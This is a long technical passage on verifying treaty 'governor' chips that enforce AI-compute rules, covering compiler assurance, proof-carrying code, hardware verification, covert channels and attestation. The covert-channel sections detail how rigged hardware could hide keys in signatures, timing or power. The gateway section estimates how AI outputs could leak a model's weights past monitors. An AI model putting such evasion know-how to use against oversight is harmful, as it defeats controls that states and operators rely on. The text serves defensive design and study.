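They reported more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The GCC version in one Ubuntu Linux release compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger. Programmers often turn off optimisation to avoid such bugs, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with it off.

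Developers have fixed most of the bugs that Csmith found in these two compilers. But an insider who finds even one bug that nobody else has noticed could write source code that satisfies its proof and misbehaves only after compilation.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. The parties could therefore compile the policy code with a second compiler and compare the two binaries' outputs on millions of test jobs. This would catch many accidental bugs, but not a bug that only a secret 128-bit number triggers.

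Undefined behaviour is another danger. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds, such as letting a signed number overflow. A compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never happens, and if it does, the binary may do anything. Suppose a programmer stores the chip count as a signed number and adds the test `if (count + 1 < count)` to reject the job if the count overflows. The compiler may treat the condition as always false and delete the check. Yang and colleagues mention a real case in Google's Native Client, a sandbox for running untrusted code. Programmers accidentally introduced an undefined operation while reorganising some code, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

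Correct optimisations can also leak information through timing. The loop that counts the chips in a job goes through the whole list, so it should take equally long for every job. But a compiler could insert a test that skips the addition when an entry is 0. The verdicts would stay correct, but each chip in the job would lengthen the check. On a processor that runs 100 million steps a second, one extra step per chip would make a job on 4,000 chips take 10 microseconds longer to check than a job on 3,000.

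### CompCert and CakeML

One remedy is a compiler with a proof that covers every program it translates. The best-known example is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues began in 2005. It accepts almost all of C and produces code for four processor families, including ARM and RISC-V.

Greenman (2015), in *CompCert Overview*, summarises its guarantee: whatever an observer can see the compiled code do, the source code could also do. In symbols:

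*For every program S without undefined behaviour:* if CompCert translates S into B, then behaviours(B) ⊆ behaviours(S)

A program's behaviour here is a record of its interactions with the outside world. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023) describes this record as consisting of calls to external functions and volatile accesses, the reads and writes that programmers use to control hardware. A governor's record would include every byte it sends.

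The formula has the same form as refinement, so a proof that the source gives the right verdicts carries over to the compiled code. But the record doesn't include time, so CompCert could turn code that answers within ten seconds into code that takes eleven, which would break the availability property. It could also add the timing leak in the counting loop.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert with Csmith. They found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs produced instructions that the assembler rejected because they contained numbers too large for their 16-bit fields. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong code from the verified middle part of the compiler, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front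 end.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) identify places where errors could still enter, including the formal models of C and the processor and the way CompCert calls outside algorithms. CompCert's correctness theorem also stops at assembly code, which ordinary unverified tools then turn into the finished binary. A saboteur would try these places first, but they are much smaller than a whole compiler.

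CompCert is practical enough for aircraft. In March 2026 its developers announced that it had qualified for a flight computer on the ATR 42 and 72, the first time that a compiler could count towards the certification of critical avionics software. On 64-bit ARM processors, code compiled with CompCert runs about 90% as fast as code compiled by GCC with light optimisation, according to the CompCert manual.

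Somebody has to compile CompCert too, which brings back Thompson's problem of the corrupted compiler. Ramana Kumar and colleagues addressed this in CakeML, a verified compiler they presented in 2014 for a language in the ML family. They ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, which made the compilation itself part of a proof. Their theorem therefore covers the compiler's own binary. It also covers the parser and reaches all the way to machine code, but it has one exception:

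behaviours(B) ⊆ behaviours(S) ∪ {behaviours of S that stop early for lack of memory}

This exception is a risk to an inspected party, because a kill switch could work by using up the governor's memory after a trigger. The parties would need a further proof that the policy code never runs out of memory. CakeML programs also clear unused memory automatically, at moments that are hard to predict, which makes deadlines harder to guarantee.

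### seL4's binary proof

The parties could check that the compiler translated one program correctly, rather than prove the compiler correct for all programs. NICTA's *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013) traces this method, called translation validation, to work by Amir Pnueli and colleagues in 1998. The parties can use any ordinary compiler, because the check doesn't assume that the compiler is correct.

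In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein used the method to extend seL4's source-level proof to a GCC-compiled binary. They had first tried CompCert, but its proof and seL4's define the meaning of C code separately, in incompatible logics. The two definitions might have disagreed, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard to control hardware.

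Their method has three steps:

1. One tool starts from the C program as seL4's existing proof defines it, and converts it into a graph of simple steps, such as assignments and tests.
2. Another tool starts from the binary. It uses a detailed model of ARM processors to turn the machine instructions into mathematical functions, proves that each function matches its instructions, and converts the functions into the same kind of graph.
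3. Automatic solvers compare the graphs one function at a time. They try to prove that the binary gives the same results as the source for all inputs.

Loops need an extra proof step. For the loop that counts chips, the tool might guess that one processor register holds `i` and another holds `count` at the start of each round. It would then prove that if this is true in one round, it is true in the next. If the compiler has rearranged the loop so much that no such match exists, the proof fails even though the binary may be correct.

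Sewell and colleagues worked with a newer version of seL4, which had about 9,500 lines of C. They tried two levels of optimisation:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Tool gave up | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

The kernel runs 15% to 20% slower at level 1, a small slowdown for a proof that covers nearly all of it. The proof leaves out 26 functions at that level. Of these, 21 control the hardware directly and were also left out of seL4's source proof, three contain nested loops, and two had some of the hardware operations merged into them. The proof also leaves out the kernel's assembly code and the loading of the binary into memory.

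These exclusions would matter more in a governor, whose hardware-control code might open the connections between chips, read the clock and handle the keys. The parties would have to keep that code very short or extend the processor model to cover it.

Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs but did find a gap in the source proof. C compilers may assume that a program never uses one piece of memory for two incompatible types of data at once. The existing proof had not specifically addressed this rule, and the kernel's memory allocation broke it. The binary was still correct because GCC had not applied any optimization that the violation made unsafe. A later version of GCC might, so the parties would have to repeat the check whenever they changed compilers.

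Later work left less to be taken on trust. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an effort to repeat the solvers' reasoning with more dependable tools. Sewell's doctoral thesis extended the method to more complex optimisations and some timing questions.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996. The recipient of a program publishes a policy, and the sender supplies the binary with a proof that it meets the policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. Their kernel only had to check the supplied proof, whereas Linux's eBPF verifier has to analyse each program itself.

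Two rival states could use the same arrangement for policy code:

1. The parties sign the hash of a file that contains the specification, a model of the governor's processor and the permitted axioms.
2. A state that wants to introduce or amend policy code sends the others a binary and a proof.
3. Each recipient uses its own software to work out, from the binary and the signed file, exactly what the proof has to show. It ignores any version of that statement from the sender.
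4. The recipient runs its own proof checker on an isolated machine, with a time limit so that the sender can't stall it with an endless proof.
5. If the proof passes, the recipient signs the binary. If the proof is missing or fails, it doesn't.
6. Governors load only binaries that all the required parties have signed.

A state can then refuse a binary without finding a fault in it, because the sender has to prove that it meets the specification. Such a proof is easier to demand now that AI systems can write long proofs. If someone alters the binary on the way, the statement in step 3 changes, and the old proof will normally no longer prove it. If it still does, the altered binary also meets the specification. A refusal should leave the previous version running, since otherwise any state could stop the chips by refusing an update.

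The recipients don't need to know whether the sender used CompCert, combined a source proof with translation validation, or wrote the machine instructions by hand. But if states stop sharing source code for this reason, they lose the chance to notice something the specification failed to forbid.

Drzevitzky's *Proof-Carrying Hardware* extended the idea to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The prototype checked circuits that enforce rules about which parts of a chip may use which memory, a task similar to a governor's. Measurements confirmed that the work of verification shifted from the recipient to the sender. For circuits with memory, though, the proofs covered only a limited number of clock cycles, so a hidden function that activated later would have passed the check.

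### Knox and Parfait

A proof about a binary usually relies on a model of what each instruction does. Such models often leave out how long an instruction takes, and the processor's circuits may not match the model. Knox and Parfait avoid both problems by including the processor's circuit description in the proof.

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are small devices that guard a secret and perform a few operations with it. Its definition of security uses two extra programs. A driver describes how an honest computer sends a request to the device and reads its reply. An emulator imitates the signals on the device's wires without access to the secrets, and can only query the specification.

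*There is an emulator for which:* (device, driver + device) ≈ (emulator + specification, specification)

The left item in each pair is what an attacker sees on the wires, and the right item is what an honest user gets. ≈ means that nobody can tell the two pairs apart, even by switching between the two views and sending malformed signals. If the emulator can reproduce every signal in every clock cycle from the specification's answers alone, the signals can't contain any information beyond those answers.

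For the 4,096-chip rule, the emulator would receive the answer "yes", but not whether the job linked 3,000 chips or 4,000. If the real governor replied one cycle later for the larger job, no emulator could imitate both cases, and the proof would fail. A kill switch would also make the proof fail, because an honest user would not get the answer that the specification requires.

Knox caught a bug of this kind in a device that releases a secret to anyone with the right PIN and allows ten wrong guesses. GCC had compiled the PIN check so that the device took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the counter after a right one. An attacker could enter a guess and cut the power between those two times. A wrong guess would then go unrecorded, so the attacker could try every PIN. The source code looked correct, and the device would have passed ordinary tests. In another device, the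 compiler had moved an important memory write ahead of one that should have come first.

Knox could not handle public-key signatures, which a governor needs for its reports, because the mathematics was too far from the circuit for an automatic solver to connect them in one step. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, which uses smaller steps between five levels: the specification, a language designed for proofs, C, assembly and the circuit. The paper proves that if each level is secure relative to the one above it, the circuit is secure relative to the specification. Parfait's form of refinement preserves secrecy along this chain, which ordinary refinement can fail to do.

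Together, the two projects verified seven combinations of software and hardware. Sizes are in lines of code:

| Device | Specification | Software | Hardware | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup (Knox) | 60 | 190 | 2,670 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher (Knox) | 150 | 240 | 3,020 | 1.3 hours |
| Login-code token (Knox) | 180 | 360 | 2,950 | 52 minutes |
| Password hasher, PicoRV32 processor (Parfait) | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 minutes |
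| Password hasher, Ibex processor (Parfait) | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Certificate signer, PicoRV32 processor (Parfait) | 40 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Certificate signer, Ibex processor (Parfait) | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |

The Knox specifications include definitions of standard algorithms, while Parfait takes those from an existing library. Once Parfait was working, adding the password hasher took its developers two hours. Moving to a different processor took another two hours and ten new lines of proof. They developed the first device along with the tools and don't say how long it took.

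Both proofs depend on several assumptions. People have to read the specification and the driver and agree that they are right. Parfait's tools use different logics connected by arguments on paper, so no single program checks the whole chain. Part of the compiler chain above CompCert also has only a proof on paper. Both projects assume the attacker sees digital signals but can't measure the device's power use, heat or radio emissions, though an inspected party could measure all of these in its own data centre. Knox also requires people to check by hand that the emulator doesn't work out secret keys by brute force, since an emulator that did could imitate a leaking device.

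Knox also can't handle true random numbers, because its specifications must be deterministic. Parfait's certificate signer computes the unpredictable number in each signature from a secret key and a counter, which leaves no room to hide data in that number. Zhao (2024) extended the definition to devices with a true random number generator.

### How close this comes to a governor

Parfait's certificate signer already does part of a governor's work. It stores a key, takes a request, computes an answer and signs it. It runs on Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan, though the researchers had to replace Ibex's multiplier and change how the processor resets.

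Code that counts chips might not be much harder to verify. Parfait checked the signer on Ibex at about 300 clock cycles a second. If counting took ten cycles per entry, a list of a million chips would take ten million cycles, or about nine hours to check at that rate, assuming the list's length didn't slow the solver.

Speed is a bigger problem. The verified signer produces 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 8.1 when GCC compiles the same software. The slower rate is enough for occasional reports, but a governor that had to check signed messages from 4,095 others would need about an hour if each check took as long as a signature. The governors could share the work, or use a special circuit for signatures. The proofs for two of the Knox devices covered small hashing circuits.

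The governor must also watch the chip's traffic. At 100 million steps a second and four bytes a step, Ibex could read at most 400 megabytes a second, while the links between advanced AI chips carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. To keep up, the governor would need much larger circuits working in parallel, or a faster processor. Parfait's devices handle one command at a time, and its developers say that high-performance processors, which execute instructions out of order, would require new techniques.

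Designers could divide the governor in two. A small verified part would hold the keys and control everything that leaves the device, while a larger part would watch the traffic and pass the small part only a chip count. Information leaked by the larger part could then leave the device only through the verdict and its timing. But the larger part could still exempt some chips by reporting a false count, or block a job by reporting one that was too high. The inspecting party would gain much less from this design than the inspected party.

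### What each state must still trust

| Remedy | What a state no longer has to trust | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | The verified steps of the compilation | The compiler's models of the language and processor, and any steps outside the proof |
| Translation validation | The compiler and the C parser | The processor model, the comparison tools and solvers, and any functions they skipped |
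| Proof-carrying code | The sender and all of the sender's tools | The processor model, and the recipient's own checker and statement generator |
| Knox and Parfait | The processor's design, including its timing | The driver, the circuit model, the solvers and, in Parfait, the links on paper |

All four also depend on the specification, and on the factory having made the circuit that its designers described.

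Proof-carrying code suits two rivals best because each state can write for itself nearly everything it has to trust. The main exception is the processor model, which both sides have to share. A false entry in the model could hide a function just as effectively as a false axiom could. As with the specification, each state could write its own version, and the parties could settle any differences by running the disputed instructions on real chips. For a processor as small as Ibex, they could also prove that the circuit description follows the model.

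The processor model also assumes nobody interferes with the chip while it runs. An inspected party could disturb its governor's power supply at the right moment, so the processor skips the comparison with 4,096 or reads a wrong value from memory. Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* describes a version of CompCert that adds protections against such faults, with proofs that they work under a stated attack model. One protection guards against data being corrupted as the processor loads it from memory.

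## Covert channels in the chip's own reports

A proof about the policy code protects the inspected party only if its governors run that code on the circuits their designers described. The inspected party may doubt that they do, yet its governors keep sending signed messages to a rival. It therefore needs defences outside the governors that examine each message before it leaves the building. This is difficult because a signature looks like hundreds of random bits, and some of those bits could form a covert channel, a way to send information through a feature meant for something else.

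### Simmons and the missile silos

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found this problem in arms control equipment. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, but not which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes the need for message signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. He discovered that the signatures could carry hidden information that nobody else could detect. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos, because 2^10 is 1,024.

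ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells a longer account by Simmons. Under the plan, each silo would have had a sealed unit containing a missile sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. Trucks would have kept moving missiles and dummies between silos, but a module that secretly reported locations would have made this pointless. The National Security Agency accepted that such a leak was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States dropped the plan because of its cost. Some of the background is uncertain, since Simmons wrote the account about 20 years later and a reader of the blog doubts the description of the SALT II treaty.

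Simmons restated the problem as a story about two prisoners. A warden lets them exchange messages as long as the warden can read everything. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they authenticate their messages, and they hide an escape plan in the authentication. Simmons called this hidden path a subliminal channel. With a governor, the inspected party corresponds to the warden, and the governor and the inspecting party correspond to the prisoners.

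The simplest example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) carries one bit. Every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host country decrypts whichever form the device sends and finds the message it expected. The accomplice, who can tell the two forms apart, reads one as 0 and the other as 1.

### Leaking a key in 26 reports

Many signature schemes use a new random number for every signature, which gives a dishonest device far more than two forms to choose from. Simmons used a scheme by ElGamal as an example. The signer has a private key u and picks a random number r. The signature on a message m consists of a number x, computed from r, and a number y that satisfies

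m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here p is a public prime number, and "mod p − 1" means that only the remainder after dividing by p − 1 counts. Someone who knows u can rearrange the equation:

r = (m − ux) ÷ y (mod p − 1)

A dishonest device can therefore use a secret message as r, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. The recipient needs the private key to read the hidden bits, so it could also forge the governor's reports.

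A device can also leak information to someone who doesn't have the private key. Peter (1993), in a post to the cypherpunks mailing list, suggested signing repeatedly with different random numbers until the result has the right parity. A saboteur could extend this to 10 bits by planting a secret number K in the governor:

1. Sign the verdict with a new random number.
2. Hash the signature together with K.
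3. If the first 10 bits of the hash match the next 10 bits of the secret, send the report. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The inspecting party hashes the signature with K and reads the 10 bits. The signature looks exactly like a normal one to anyone without K. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the governor needs about 1,024 attempts per report. At 10 bits per report, leaking a 256-bit key takes 26 reports, or just over a day if the governor reports every hour.

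| Hidden bits per report | Average attempts per report | Reports needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 13 |

A short deadline for each report would not reliably prevent this. Parfait's certificate signer produces 8.1 signatures a second when compiled with GCC, and at that speed 1,024 attempts take about two minutes. But in ElGamal's scheme x doesn't depend on the message, so a governor could search for suitable random numbers while idle and store them until a report was due.

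Using less randomness doesn't solve the problem either. In *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (2015), Ateniese, Magri and Venturi show that an altered device can leak its signing key even when each signature uses only one random bit, if the recipient can work out that bit from the signature.

### Signatures that the inspected party can check

The governor could compute its "random" number from the message and its private key by a fixed rule, as the widely used scheme EdDSA does. An honest governor could then produce only one signature per message. But nobody without the private key can check that the governor followed the rule, and a signature made with any other number is just as valid. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* demonstrates a high-capacity channel of this kind, with examples including signed clock signals and sensor data, and finds that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection.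 According to *Subliminal channels in high-speed signatures* (Hartl, 2018), engineers have known about such channels and tolerated them since the 1980s.

Revealing the key later is one way to make a fixed rule checkable. Simmons describes systems that give the host the key after each exchange so that it can look for hidden content. A governor could use a new key for each report and reveal it once the inspecting party has confirmed receipt. The inspected party would then recompute the signature and compare it with the one sent. A cheating governor could leak only what fitted in one report before being caught. The governor would have to publish all its public keys before it handled any secrets, because new keys can carry hidden bits too.

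A scheme with only one valid signature per message prevents the leak in advance. In a simple form of RSA with a properly formed key, the signature is the one number s for which

s^e = h (mod n)

where e and n are the public key and h comes from the message by a public rule. Any other s is invalid. Ateniese and colleagues prove that an attacker can't exploit such a scheme as long as the altered device always produces valid signatures.

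The inspected party can check this condition with a filter that blocks invalid signatures. For some schemes, the filter can also replace each valid signature with a different, randomly chosen one for the same message. But if the filter keeps working after it rejects a signature, the governor can send one bit at a time by making signatures valid or invalid. Ateniese and colleagues prove that such a filter must shut down permanently after the first invalid signature. A single hardware fault would then block all further signatures from the governor, so the parties would need an agreed procedure for inspecting and replacing it.

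For schemes that need a random number, the governor and a computer belonging to the inspected party can generate it together. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives a method for DSA, a scheme similar to ElGamal's:

1. The governor picks a number k′ and sends g^k′, where g is a public number. This commits the governor to k′ without revealing it.
2. The computer picks a number k″ and sends it.
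3. The governor signs with k = k′ × k″.
4. The computer uses g^k′ and k″ to check that the governor used this k.

The governor can't choose k, and k stays hidden from the computer, which could otherwise use it to work out the private key. But the computer receives g^k′ before it picks k″, so it can try different values of k″ until the signature has a particular pattern. A saboteur who had altered the inspected party's computer could use this channel, which Simmons named the cuckoo's channel. The computer can close it by sending a hash of k″ before step 1.

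A governor could still leak information through a "fail-stop" channel, by failing to sign whenever k lacks the right pattern. Sending 10 bits in one report this way would take about 1,000 failures, which would be obvious. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed joint random numbers for treaty observation posts, with the host country as warden. He accepted that a device could send one bit by halting, because the warden would notice. Teşeleanu (2021), in *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures*, describes the fail-stop channel and the cuckoo's channel in two later protocols intended to be free of hidden channels. Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, asks whether anyone can ever force the hidden capacity to exactly zero.

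### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could forge RSA, DSA and EdDSA signatures, so a treaty meant to last for decades would probably need post-quantum signature schemes, which rely on problems that seem hard even for quantum computers.

Signatures made with ML-DSA, a leading American signature standard, can hide an unusually large amount of data. Galteland and Gjøsteen (2019), in *Subliminal channels in post-quantum digital signature schemes*, searched the schemes submitted to NIST for such channels. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, built on their work and modified an existing ML-DSA library so that each signature could hide 2,272 to 4,448 bytes, depending on the security level. Unmodified software still accepted the signatures.

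Reading the hidden bytes requires part of the secret key, but a governor could leak that part first. ML-DSA derives the whole secret key from a 256-bit seed, which the governor could send in 26 reports at 10 bits each. After that, hourly reports could carry about 54 kilobytes a day, even at the lowest capacity. That is far too little for a large AI model but plenty for passwords, encryption keys and a description of the model's design.

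Most of the remedies work poorly with ML-DSA. Each message has many valid signatures, and there is no known way for a filter to swap one for another. Generating the random numbers jointly is difficult too, because an honest signer discards most of its signing attempts so that its signatures don't reveal its key. A dishonest governor could discard an attempt because it lacked the right pattern, and an outsider couldn't tell that from an honest discard.

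Hash-based signatures are more promising. In LMS, a standard scheme of this type, the signer prepares a long list of one-time keys, and the public key commits it to all of them. Each signature uses the next key on the list. The signer's only other choice is a random number that it hashes with the message. If the governor and the inspected party's computer generate that number together, nobody knows how to produce a second valid signature. A list of 2^20 keys would cover hourly reports for about 120 years.

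LMS signatures are larger than those in common use today. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) gives 2.5 to 12 kilobytes for LMS and a similar scheme, XMSS. LMS also requires the governor to have a counter that survives power cuts, because using a one-time key twice could let others forge the governor's signature. SLH-DSA doesn't need the counter, but its signatures take up to 49.8 kilobytes. SLH-DSA also lets the signer create some of its keys later, which gives a dishonest device more choices.

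A more general remedy is for the inspected party to keep the signature and send a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature on the verdict. The proof would reveal nothing else about the signature, so the governor's choices would never reach the inspecting party. In principle this works with any signature scheme, including ML-DSA, but it takes much more computation and adds a complicated proof system to the trusted base.

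Governors also need random numbers to set up encrypted links with each other. *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* (Duverger, Fouque and colleagues, 2026) studies filters for that step.

### Timing, length, errors and power

Even with a perfect signature, a report can carry hidden information in other ways. A US government guide in *The Rainbow Books* series distinguishes storage channels, in which the sender changes something the receiver can read, from timing channels, in which the sender changes when something happens. A governor could use both:

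| Feature | Example of what the governor could vary | Hidden bits | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sending the report in any millisecond of a ten-second window | 13 per report | Release every report exactly at the deadline |
| Length | Adding 0 to 255 bytes of padding | 8 per report | Use one fixed length, with zeros as padding |
| Error codes | Choosing among 16 codes | 4 per error | Send outsiders one standard error message |
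| Order | Sending eight chips' reports in any order | 15 per set | Sort by serial number |
| Power use | Running hard or idling in each of ten seconds | 10 per report | Filter the supply and blur outside readings |

The timing channel in this example carries more bits than the 10-bit signature channel and doesn't require repeated signing. The inspected party can close it with an ordinary computer that holds each report until its scheduled time. The computer can also reject reports with the wrong length or format.

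Failures are harder to control because real hardware sometimes fails. Suppose the treaty tolerates failures in 1% of reports. If the verdict is otherwise always yes, information theory limits the leak to

−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per report

With hourly reports, a governor would need a little over four months to leak a 256-bit key. If the inspected party replaced the key every month, only about 58 bits of each key could escape, leaving far too many unknown bits to guess. The new key must not be computed from the old one, or the governor could keep leaking the old key until the recipient had enough of it to work out the new one.

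The inspected party can usually stop outsiders from measuring power use inside its building, but the verification scheme that Baker and colleagues propose includes power sensors. A rigged governor could send signals through these sensors by varying its own or the chip's workload. The parties could limit this by giving inspectors only rounded hourly averages of the readings, although these would be less useful for catching hidden jobs.

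The inspecting party also worries about power use, because the inspected party can attach instruments to its own governors to measure it. Researchers used 10,000 power measurements to recover secret keys from a 2024 version of Adams Bridge, an open ML-DSA circuit designed for Caliptra. An inspected party with a governor's signing key could forge that governor's reports.

### What constant-time proofs add

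Ordinary correctness proofs, and even seL4's proof about information flow, leave out timing. A constant-time proof covers much of this gap by showing that:

*For every two runs with the same public inputs:* same instructions in the same order, same memory addresses, and same inputs to any instruction whose speed depends on them

A program with this property never uses a secret to decide which instruction comes next or where to look in memory. It also never gives a secret to an instruction such as division, which takes longer for some numbers than others on many processors. If nothing else affects the processor's speed, both runs take exactly the same time. The proof therefore fails if the code contains a deliberate delay that depends on a key.

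Automated tools can look for violations, and *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) applies several of them to newer post-quantum signature schemes under review at NIST. ML-DSA can't strictly satisfy the definition, because the number of discarded attempts varies between signatures. Provers usually treat that number as public.

These proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware. If the governor shares memory with the AI chip, a busy chip may slow the governor down, and the delay may reveal something about the workload even if the code is constant-time. A governor should therefore have its own memory. Constant-time proofs also don't cover leaks through power use, heat or radio emissions. Designers can reduce power leaks by splitting each secret into random pieces and processing them separately, but proofs of this technique rely on simplified models of how circuits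 use power.

A fixed release time is cruder than a proof, but it works even if the governor's code or circuit differs from the approved version. The inspected party would want both, because the proof also covers timing that other programs in the data centre could observe.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, combine several of these fixes in a design for a whole data centre. Their gateway would intercept the traffic on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world and send the inspecting party a hash of it, while the inspected party stored the data.

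Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and require the inspected party to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the computation and check that the output matched. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The design addresses two fears. The inspecting party fears that the operator will smuggle out the results of an undeclared job, while the inspected party fears that the gateway will send its rival more than hashes. Outgoing traffic goes through these steps:

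1. **Joint coin flips.** A device from each side helps to choose random values in advance, by the same method that two states could use to choose a constant together.
2. **Rewritten headers.** Each packet of data has a header with fields the sender can choose, such as port numbers. Someone who used port 5000 for 0 and port 5001 for 1 could send about 10 megabytes a day over 1,000 connections a second. The gateway replaces such fields with the jointly chosen values and keeps a table so that replies still arrive.
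3. **Fixed timing.** The gateway holds packets and releases them on a schedule.
4. **Hashing.** A processor that the inspecting party trusts hashes the contents and sends only the hashes, over a separate optical fibre.
5. **Fixed timing for the hashes.** A device that the inspected party controls releases the hashes on its own schedule, so the hash processor can't signal through their timing.

Each side can watch the other's equipment through passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and contain no processor or code. One splitter gives the inspected party a copy of every hash, which it can recompute from its own data. Another lets the inspecting party confirm that the timing device didn't change the hashes. Optical isolators prevent anyone from interfering through the monitoring fibres. Both sides therefore have to trust the physics of the splitters, but they don't need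 a processor that both trust.

A hash avoids the problem with signatures because it has only one correct value. The inspected party can compute that value without a secret key, which it can't do for a governor's signature.

Inspectors can recover a very short text from its hash by hashing every likely text and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens, or word fragments, in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

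They also estimate how much information could still escape:

| Remaining channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in AI outputs | 0.1 bits per token, or 40 million bits a second at worst | Make the computation exactly repeatable |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second | Fix the number of packets per connection |
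| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Watch the failure rate, or add fake failures at random |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more than their number, so the gateway would fix the order too.

The figure for AI outputs assumes that 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and that the attacker controls every output. At the estimated leak rate, an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. This leak is possible because rerunning an AI computation can give slightly different numbers, so a checker has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work in which reruns match bit for bit under fixed conditions, which could bring this leak close to zero. The failure channel is much smaller, but its 1,000 bits a day could still carry nearly four 256-bit keys.

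These figures are calculations, and nobody has yet tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, far below the 100 billion of a typical data-centre link. Others, however, have built similar traffic filters that run at 100 billion bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a hardware demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

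The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out every other way for information to leave the building, including through radio signals, power lines and heat. It doesn't restrict hidden information in incoming data, so an ordinary-looking request to an AI model could still carry the trigger for a kill switch.

The gateway monitors only the data that crosses the edge of the data centre, so it can't count the chips in a job or enforce the 4,096-chip rule. The parties could still put splitters and a timing device on the cable that carries the governors' reports. A few kilobytes an hour from each governor would be much easier to control than a data centre's entire output.

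## Checking which code a chip runs, now and after updates

A gateway can limit what leaves a data centre, but it can't show that the governors inside are running the approved policy code. After two states have proved a binary correct and matched its hash, an operator could still load different code. The states therefore need each governor to report which code it is running, and a reason to trust that report.

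### From read-only memory to a signed hash

Secure boot and measured boot both act when a device starts. Secure boot refuses to run code that lacks the right signatures. Measured boot records the hash of each program before running it. A governor would use both:

1. **Fixed code starts.** The processor begins with a short program called the boot ROM. The factory builds it into the chip, and nobody can change it afterwards.
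2. **The boot ROM checks the signatures.** It hashes the next program and counts the valid signatures on that hash. In the sample code that Petrie and Aarne give for updates, at least k of n approving parties must have signed. The code skips repeated signatures from one party, which could otherwise approve an update alone by submitting its signature k times.
3. **It checks the version.** It compares the program's version number with a stored minimum, so that an operator can't reinstall an old release with a known flaw.
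4. **It records the hash.** The hash goes into a register that software can add to but not overwrite.
5. **Each program repeats these steps for the next one,** ending with the policy code and its settings.
6. **Another state asks for a report.** It sends a new random number. The governor signs that number together with the register's value and its own identity.
7. **The other state compares.** It works out what the register should contain from binaries it compiled itself.

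The signed report in step 6 is an attestation. The random number stops an operator from replaying an old one. Each addition to the register in step 4 follows the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Every value depends on the one before it, so changing any program, or the order in which they ran, changes the final value. The settings have to go in too, because stored settings alone made some of the Polish trains lock.

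To check the signature, a state also needs to know which keys belong to genuine governors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of device keys, so outsiders can confirm the tables agree.

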